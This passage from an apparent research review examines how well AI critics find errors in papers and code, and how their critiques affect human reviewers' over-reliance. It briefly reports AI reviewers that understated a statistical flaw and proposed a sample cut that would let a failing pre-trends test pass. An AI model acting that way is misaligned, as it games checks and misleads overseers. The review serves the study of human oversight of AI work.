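The result is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme. This is the parallel trends assumption. Suppose three surveys found these average levels of the marker (the figures are invented):

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey, after the scheme began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
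| Urban | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Inflammation was already rising faster in the cities before the scheme began, which could explain the scheme's whole apparent effect in reducing inflammation. That effect is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 between the second and third surveys, and the same calculation for the first two surveys, before the scheme, also gives 0 − 0.3 = −0.3.

A critic might make any of these complaints:

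- Inflammation was already rising faster in the cities. This is true. To confirm it, the reviewer has to obtain the earlier data, select people in the same way as the analysis did and repeat the calculation.
- The cities introduced health insurance of their own in the same years. The survey data can't settle this. The reviewer has to look up the history of the policy and judge whether it could have affected inflammation.
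- City residents had less inflammation to begin with, so the groups aren't comparable. This sounds much like the first complaint, but it is not a valid objection, because the method subtracts any constant difference between the groups. A reviewer who doesn't know the method well could easily accept it.

If the analysis leaves out the first survey altogether, no sentence or number in it is wrong, so the critic has to notice that a check is missing.

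In the real case, an automatic test of the earlier trends found a difference about four times its standard error (t = −4). The AI reviewers' early drafts understated the problem and treated limiting the analysis to part of the sample as a possible repair. A reviewer would need some statistics to see why that is dangerous. The standard error grows as the sample shrinks, so with a ninth of the people, a difference of the same size would give a t of only about −1.3. That is not statistically significant, so the analysis would pass the test even though the trends differed as much as before. Later rounds of AI review treated the flaw as a reason not to publish, and the person in charge refused to approve the study.

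### Errors that authors have admitted

Papers whose authors have admitted a mistake are a source of natural errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 91 such errors from 83 published papers that their authors had corrected or withdrawn. Ten AI models received the full text and figures and had to list each error and its location.

OpenAI's o3 did best on SPOT, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. At that precision, a reader has to check about 16 complaints to find one listed error, which would take eight hours at half an hour each. SPOT counts any complaint that isn't on its list as false, so the true precision could be higher. But when experts went through the models' complaints about a few withdrawn papers, they found only one real error missing from the list, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square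 metres.

The experts' notes show why checking takes so long. o3 objected that a chemistry paper recommended an acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 moles per litre but used 0.2 in its experiments. The 0.2 was the acid's concentration before mixing. If 0.05 ml of that acid goes into a total of 1 ml, for example, the final concentration is 0.01, within the recommended range. The paper didn't include this calculation, so the expert had to reconstruct it. In a mathematics paper, o3 claimed that a formula contained a wrong term. The formula was correct, but recognising this required knowledge of several specialised subjects, and the real gap was elsewhere in the paper. When the experts remained unsure about a complaint, Son and colleagues asked the paper's authors.

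SPOT contains hardly any errors like a flawed control group. It has 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images and 18 mismatches between numbers, but only two errors in the set-up of an experiment. SPOT also excludes errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code.

Newer models do much better on proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's own tool, PAT, on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. PAT divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones and combines the findings into one report. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and PAT found 89.7% (26 of 29). Because the test had only 29 errors, PAT's true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

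The real improvement since o3 is smaller than the rise from 21.1% to 89.7%. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, and comes from stricter grading. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors within four attempts. Some of the withdrawal notices may also have been in the newer model's training data, since SPOT's papers date from 2024 onwards.

In mathematics, a critic can sometimes make a complaint much easier to check by giving a counterexample. Gemini on its own accepted a false claim in a paper on Banach spaces. PAT constructed a specific case in which the claim fails, so a reader only had to verify that case.

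These recall figures don't include false complaints, but a survey of authors gives some idea of how common those are. Google offered PAT to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Of those who answered the survey, 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. More than 90% still found it helpful, and 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML reported that it had found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions but only 857 authors answered, so satisfied users may be overrepresented.

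Authors can also judge complaints about their own papers better than most people can, because they know why they took each step. A reviewer of an AI-written analysis may have nobody to ask about the reasons for a step.

### Errors inserted into new papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used papers that were too new for the models to have seen. They had AI models insert 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were of four types: wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, misreported citations and general faults such as a contradiction between the abstract and the main text. Twelve AI reviewers then looked for them. Four of these, all working from the same detailed instructions or a version of them, found the following shares of the errors in astrophysics:

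| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

Claude found more numerical and mathematical errors when it could run programs. Skepthical, the researchers' own tool, combines models from three companies and always retrieves the cited papers, which probably explains its lead on citation errors. That lead disappeared in machine learning, where the models seemed to have already learned the literature. GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of all errors there and Skepthical 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

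The choice of model made the largest difference. When told only to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two smaller models that other developers had trained on reviews found almost no errors in either field.

Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on unaltered copies of the papers. This is a different measure from o3's precision on SPOT, which looks far worse. Zubeldia and colleagues counted only complaints about definite errors, leaving out tentative or debatable ones, and used AI judges and automatic checks to decide which were false. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which reports a test with 100 errors planted in 10 papers, argues that researchers can now measure recall but not precision, because experts would have to verify every complaint by hand.

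Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. A changed number or sentence usually contradicts the rest of the paper, but a badly chosen control group may not, because the whole analysis uses it. In the test with 100 planted errors, all the systems struggled with omissions. A missing comparison of earlier trends would be an omission.

The way a model reads a paper can affect how many errors it finds. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that a tool with a running summary of the paper found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single reading did. It was hardly better at finding altered mathematical symbols, which a model can often detect from the surrounding lines. Explicit instructions also help. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a prompt that asked for verification raised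 the detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. The test used two older, openly available models, and with an ordinary prompt neither found any error that reversed a trend.

### Errors in AI-written answers

SPOT and the tests with inserted errors used ordinary research papers, although some of the authors may have had AI help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, include AI-written work in a group of five data sets with errors that experts have checked:

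| Data set | Text to check | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95 questions in mathematics, science and finance | solutions by human experts | GPT-4 inserted them |
| 319 medical questions | answers by GPT-4 | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| 452 arguments on law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban | arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | the models had to argue for both the right and the wrong answer |
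| 191 advanced science questions | step-by-step solutions, most drafted by GPT-4 | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and experts revised most of them |
| 648 programming problems | programs by people | GPT-4 inserted them |

Only the medical set consists of mistakes that a model made while trying to answer correctly. None of the sets contains a complete data analysis. The researchers tested models from late 2024 and early 2025. The models' performance varied widely, and experts did better than the best model on some tasks.

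The medical set also shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed GPT-4's answer, which took a median of 29 minutes. GPT-4 had got 80% of these difficult questions wrong according to the official answers. But each clinician agreed with the official answers only 51–59% of the time, and on 97 of the 319 questions neither clinician agreed with them. Recchia and colleagues set those 97 aside as unreliable. It might be impossible to tell whether a critic's complaint about one of them is true.

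Reviewers also disagreed about many individual sentences. In the arguments about surgery, at least one of two medical reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. If a critic matched one expert perfectly, the other would still consider many of its complaints false.

The clinicians could read GPT-4's answer before choosing their own, and it may have influenced them. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that the model did poorly on such questions. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with GPT-4 less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the official answers more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The warning made no clear difference to the others. Because the warning came partway through, practice or a change in the questions could also explain that clinician's improvement.

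### People working with an AI critique

None of these tests had scientists look for errors both with and without a critic, so they don't show whether critics help scientists find more of them. Two studies from 2026 come closer because people made decisions after AI systems had criticised the work, but neither isolates the effect of the critique.

In the first study, which included the insurance analysis, Zhu and colleagues ran 280 AI research projects on health and population data. The main experiment compared two versions over 200 runs. In one, AI agents did everything. In the other, fixed programs handled the data and calculations, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and publication. Three experts, who were not told which version they were assessing, found a critical failure in 72% of the fully automatic runs and 16% of the others.

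AI agents criticised the methods and reviewed the drafts in both versions, using the same prompts. The comparison therefore can't show what their critiques contributed. A smaller experiment with 20 runs in each condition separated the other two changes:

| Share of runs with a failure | People approve | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written programs | 45% | 70% |

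In both rows combined, human approval lowered the failure rate from 52.5% to 32.5%. With 40 runs in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 41 points, so the benefit is likely but uncertain.

The definition of failure also favours human approval. If a person refused to publish a flawed analysis, the run counted as a success. In the main experiment, the experts considered the method inadequate in 35 of the 100 runs with human approval, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs with inadequate methods therefore didn't count as failures, presumably because someone had stopped them. Without human approval or fixed programs, the method was inadequate in 69 of 100 runs. The changes therefore roughly halved the number of runs with inadequate methods, while reducing the number counted as failures by almost four fifths.

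Reviewers should stop bad studies, so counting this as a success is reasonable. But this measure doesn't penalise refusing a sound study, so a person who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long people spent on each decision or what they looked at. Their results support combining fixed programs with human decisions, but don't show how well people find errors or whether AI critiques help them do so.

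In the second study, a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four people rated a paper using a shared critique by ChatGPT 5.1, which listed the paper's strengths and weaknesses but gave no rating. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers gave 3, 6, 6 and 8. All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, but only two opened the paper. One of those two worried that the critique might be biased and thought that working this way made their assessment worse.

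The researchers suggest that the critique may have drawn the ratings towards the middle, because everyone started from the same list of strengths and weaknesses. A mistake in that list can push every rating in the same direction. If four people independently misjudge a paper by about one point each, their average is typically off by half a point, but if they all make the same mistake, it is off by the full point.

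Eight ratings are too few to show that the critique reduced disagreement. If the ratings were divided randomly between the two groups, the group with the critique would receive only fives and sixes in 15 of the 70 possible divisions, or 21% of the time. The researchers had also chosen the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed strongly, so a new group would probably have disagreed less even without a critique. The rating scale also exaggerates some differences because it has no 4 or 7, so anyone who considers a paper slightly worse than a 5 has to give it a 3.

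The groups also differed in other ways. The original reviewers had read the paper for a real decision, and their ratings date from after the authors had replied to them. To isolate the critique's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign people to rate many papers with or without a critique. They would also need papers with known errors, because closer agreement is an improvement only if the ratings become more accurate, and nobody knows the correct rating for this paper.

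## Ways of presenting critiques that keep the reviewer searching

A critique can lead a reviewer to accept a false complaint, or to skip the passages it doesn't mention. Researchers have tested several designs that might prevent this, but mostly with other kinds of AI help. Only the AI code reviewer in this table is a critic:

| Design | Habit it should reduce | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer judges first and sees the critique afterwards | both | decision aids |
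| Evidence without a verdict | accepting complaints | a fact-checking assistant |
| Arguments for both sides | accepting complaints | a chatbot and a fact-checking assistant |
| A stated level of confidence | accepting complaints | a fact-checking assistant |
| A list of points still to check | trusting silence | an AI that answers questions |
| Explanations attached to lines of code | accepting complaints | an AI code reviewer that was always right |
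| Inserted errors | none directly, but they measure trust in silence | laboratory aids with planned failures |

### Judging before seeing the critique

A reviewer who reads the whole program before opening the critique can't skip a function because the critic had no complaint about it. They may also find it easier to reject a false complaint about code they already understand. The idea of reviewing first is associated with *To trust or to think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think for themselves before they can adopt AI advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites their work as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance.

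Other studies suggest that an initial judgement gives only partial protection. Mammography readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine each image before looking at the software's marks, but they still recalled fewer of the cancers the software had missed. In *EduPanel*, experts who had already rated a video changed few of their ratings after seeing an AI's. But this before-and-after comparison can't show whether the AI's ratings would have influenced the experts more if they had seen them first.

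In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues asked every participant for a first answer, with a probability, before showing them any AI help. In the first of two experiments, participants then talked to an AI model. The odds they gave the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and more than doubled when it was wrong. These participants had only made a quick guess about an unfamiliar subject, so a programmer who has spent half an hour reviewing a change may be harder to sway.

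A full review before the critique also loses most of the time a critic could save. If a reviewer needs 40 minutes alone and 10 to check the complaints, the review takes 50 minutes. A team could limit the extra time by requiring a full first review only for risky changes. The review tool should also keep the reviewer's first list and require a reason for each removal, so that nobody drops an error just because the critic didn't mention it.

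### Evidence without a verdict

An aid can also give people information and leave the judgement to them. Google DeepMind researchers compared this with fuller kinds of help in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. A typical claim was that certain elements act as fertilizers for algae.

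The aid was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They used the most common verdict and measured the aid's confidence as the share of runs that agreed with it.

The aid was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers wanted to send these sentences to people and leave the rest to the aid, so they tested which parts of its output would help people.

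They divided participants into ten groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked alone, eight saw different parts of the aid's output, and one saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Five of the groups show the main differences:

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
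| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. With the reasoning and verdicts, people's accuracy rose about 15 percentage points where the aid was right and fell about 16 where it was wrong. The aid was right on more sentences than it was wrong, so accuracy rose slightly overall, but by too little to rule out chance.

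People relied too much on the aid whenever its verdict came with its evidence and reasoning, or with a confidence figure. A verdict shown alone also lowered accuracy where the aid was wrong, though not quite significantly, so the study doesn't show that a bare verdict is safe. The difference is probably due to effort, since someone who has a verdict and a paragraph defending it can agree without reading the quotations, while someone who has only the quotations must decide what they prove. The quotations may also have been sound even when the aid drew the wrong conclusion from them.

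The evidence that the full output did harm (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that the quotations helped (p = 0.023). The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still produce a p-value of 0.023 or lower about 19% of the time.

People were slower with all nine kinds of help than when working alone. They took longest when search results came without selected quotations, perhaps because they had to read everything the aid had found, and these results brought no clear gain. The selected quotations also added considerable time.

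When unaided people judged the 280 uncertain sentences and the aid judged the rest, accuracy on the whole set was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the aid alone. Accuracy was 91.3% when people had the quotations, but those people worked in a later round that was open to earlier participants, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

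In a third round, people working without help judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3%, and showing them the quotations no longer improved accuracy. Showing them the full output with a confidence figure now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Assistance that helps a beginner may therefore do nothing for a programmer who reviews code every day, or even make their reviews worse.

A critic could follow this design by quoting a suspicious line next to the line in another file that affects it, without calling either one a bug. Reviewers would have to work out the problem themselves, which should make them less likely to accept a false complaint. However, they would still know which lines the critic had selected, just as the mammography readers knew which places the software had marked. Leaving out the verdict therefore probably does little to stop reviewers from trusting the lines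 the critic didn't select.

### Arguments for both sides

If a reviewer sees the best case for accepting an answer next to the best case for rejecting it, neither can seem like the only reasonable view. Recchia and colleagues tested this partly because they doubted an earlier, more encouraging result.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. They suggested that skilful questioning had helped, for example by exposing contradictions. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about MMLU, a set of factual multiple-choice questions, they found that participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered wrongly (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

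Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have used a simpler strategy of answering what they knew and copying the chatbot on the rest. Suppose that a chatbot is right on 65 of 100 questions with four options, and that a person knows 40 of the answers. The chatbot is right on 25 of those 40 and on 40 of the other 60. Alone, the person scores about 55, because they guess about 15 of the other 60 correctly. If they copy the chatbot on those 60 instead, they score 80. They beat both the chatbot and their own unaided score without detecting any mistakes. The advantage over the chatbot shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions that people know.

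The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if the questioning itself helps. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and success on Bowman and colleagues' other test, which was on reading comprehension.

For their own first experiment, the researchers chose questions that most participants could not answer from memory. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers selected questions so that the AI's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four, but told participants only that it was right most of the time. Half of the participants read an argument for each option before questioning the AI, and the others questioned it straight away.

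After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, up from about 56%, but someone who always copied the AI's direct answer would have scored 75%. The opposing arguments made people more cautious. The odds they gave to the AI's answer roughly tripled, while the odds given by people who had not seen the arguments rose fivefold. People who had seen the arguments were also more accurate when the AI was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who had not seen the arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

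The gain where the AI was wrong comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Participants' probability estimates were also somewhat less accurate when they had read both arguments, probably because doubting an AI that is right three times out of four is often a mistake. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question, but the researchers don't report separate times for the two groups.

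Across both groups, people reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions where the AI's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together useful facts from its replies, or both. In another 20, the AI had produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation. Questioning can therefore expose errors, but it would work less well on a model that makes consistent mistakes.

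In *Human-AI Complementarity*, opposing arguments neither misled people nor helped them. They gave participants twice as much text to read as the next longest kind of help, and the researchers suspect that many participants ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the aid to argue both sides. A critic could show each criticism next to the best defence of the same line, but this would still cover only the lines it had criticized.

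### Stated confidence and points left unchecked

The fact-checking results cast doubt on whether confidence figures help reviewers decide which complaints to check most carefully. All 280 sentences had a confidence of 62% or less, and the display described even 65% as low. Yet where the aid was wrong, people who saw only its verdict and this figure still did significantly worse than people with no aid.

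The aid also warned people in several places that its output could be misleading and that its analysis might be missing some claims, but these warnings did not prevent over-reliance on the full output. Showing the confidence figure also tended to slow people down. The researchers mention other work suggesting that expressing uncertainty in words may work better than giving a number, but they didn't test this.

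A confidence figure for each complaint gives no information about the lines without complaints. To help reviewers check those lines, a critic could list what it had not done, such as running the program, opening the configuration files or trying a symbolic link. The list would give reviewers a place to start searching, but it could also make them search less if they assumed that the critic had thoroughly checked everything not on it.

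The closest test is Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

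The list did not help people answer correctly. Those who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten others, who researched the questions without AI help, also averaged 73%. Among the first 67 participants to finish, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the other 39, whom the researchers paid $15 per correct answer and allowed to stop or continue after 20 minutes.

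Poor suggestions may explain the result. Experts considered only about 40% of them likely to help a non-expert. In one question, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". One suggestion was to check whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both translations opened with the same words, so checking them could not help anyone choose.

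Researching GPT-4's answer often made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong and they were being paid for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. Someone who confirms one true statement in a long answer may come to trust its conclusion too. A programmer reviewing code might confirm that a function behaves as the AI described, then feel more certain about a program whose error is elsewhere.

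Seeing GPT-4's answer may also have made people's results more alike. Of the ten who worked without it, two scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 who had seen it. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish this, but the pattern resembles the loss of variety among the developers Tufano and colleagues studied.

### Explanations in AI code review

A critic can also explain its complaints in more detail. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, had 34 people with programming experience decide whether to accept nine real changes to small Python programs. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Every participant worked with three versions of the tool, using each for three of the changes:

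| What the tool showed | Agreement with the AI | Trust, out of 5 | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 66.7% | 3.41 | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and review comments | 89.2% | 3.77 | 148 seconds |
| The same, with explanations attached to the code | 77.5% | 3.99 | 166 seconds |

People were significantly more likely to follow the tool's recommendation when it came with review comments than when it came with no reasons. When the tool added detailed explanations, they trusted it most but followed it less often than with the comments alone (77.5% versus 89.2%), although this difference is not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Gao and colleagues suggest that details give reviewers more to object to. In their written reasons for their decisions, participants expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or doubts about it, only when they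 had the detailed explanations.

This drop is not a sign of better judgement, because GPT-4o's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so every disagreement counted as an error. One participant found GPT-4o's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the recommendation to reject, and accepted a change that the project had turned down. The experiment included no bad advice, so it can't show whether detailed explanations help people resist it.

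Many participants probably read little of the explanations. These averaged 473 words per change, which takes about two minutes to read, but participants spent only 18 seconds longer than with the comments alone. They also had to move the mouse over highlighted code to see its explanation. An error in assigning changes to versions adds some doubt, because certain combinations occurred more often than others.

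### What evidence reviewers ask for

Programmers say that they want to do more of the checking themselves when an AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. They answered the same questions about changes by people and by AI:

| Answer | Code by people | Code by AI |
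|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through critical cases is what most often convinces me to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

For AI-written code, respondents put more priority on running the program, inspecting its tests and checking how it fits the rest of the project. They relied less on test coverage as proof and more often rewrote part of the difficult logic themselves to check it. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools separate the AI's claims from evidence a person has confirmed, and show which doubts remain.

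A critic could support this way of working by suggesting critical cases for the reviewer to try, such as an empty list or a path to a neighbouring folder, without predicting what will happen. The reviewer would get help finding the cases but would still have to work out the results. This resembles the selected quotations in the fact-checking study, but none of these studies tested it with a critic. Working through the cases would also take longer than reading a finished complaint.

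What people say in a survey may differ from how they review. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged proposed code changes labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Reviewers may intend to be stricter with AI-written code and still let errors through when a change is hard to follow.

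### Inserted errors as a check on reviewers

A team can't tell from ordinary reviews whether a critic has made its reviewers less thorough, because nobody knows which errors remain. The team can find out by inserting errors into the work and measuring s from the detection formula, the share of errors missed by the critic that the reviewer finds.

To measure how a critique affects reviewers' ability to find errors it doesn't mention, a developer inserts errors into a set of programs, runs the critic, and keeps only the programs where the critic misses the inserted error. Randomly chosen reviewers then receive the critique, while the others review the same programs without it. The second group's results show how hard the errors are to find. If reviewers find 50% of the errors without the critique and 25% with it, the critique has halved their success rate.

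Measuring the difference reliably takes many reviews. With 40 programs reviewed once in each condition, the difference of 25 percentage points would have a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 45 points. At 50 minutes per review, those 80 reviews would take about 67 hours. A company that handles thousands of changes a week could spread this work over many people, but a small team would struggle to measure anything except a very large effect.

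An easier method than inserting an error is to hide one of the critic's confirmed complaints and see whether the reviewer finds the problem alone. This tests reviewers only on errors that the critic can detect, which may be easier for people to find than the ones it misses. A developer could also add a false complaint to measure how readily reviewers accept one. In both cases, the tool must reveal the test before anyone merges the code.

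Skitka applied the same principle in her flight simulator by planning which events the monitor would fail to announce. Gao and colleagues propose a related experiment for code review, in which correct and flawed recommendations would each appear with no explanation, with comments or with full explanations. This would show whether explanations help people resist bad advice. To measure how much people trust a program when the critic raises no complaint, the experiment would also have to include flawed programs that the critic had not flagged.

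Regular tests might make reviewers more careful as well as measure how careful they are, because reviewers would learn within minutes that they had missed something. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study learned the right answer after every trial, and they overlooked few of the failures their aid had missed. But if reviewers search harder only because they expect a test, the results will overstate how well they search at other times. Reviewers may also learn to recognise inserted errors.

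Rewarding reviewers for accuracy on items with known answers has had limited success. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, some participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences that the aid got wrong, this bonus raised the accuracy of people working without the aid from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant difference. People who saw the aid's evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people offered the same bonus.
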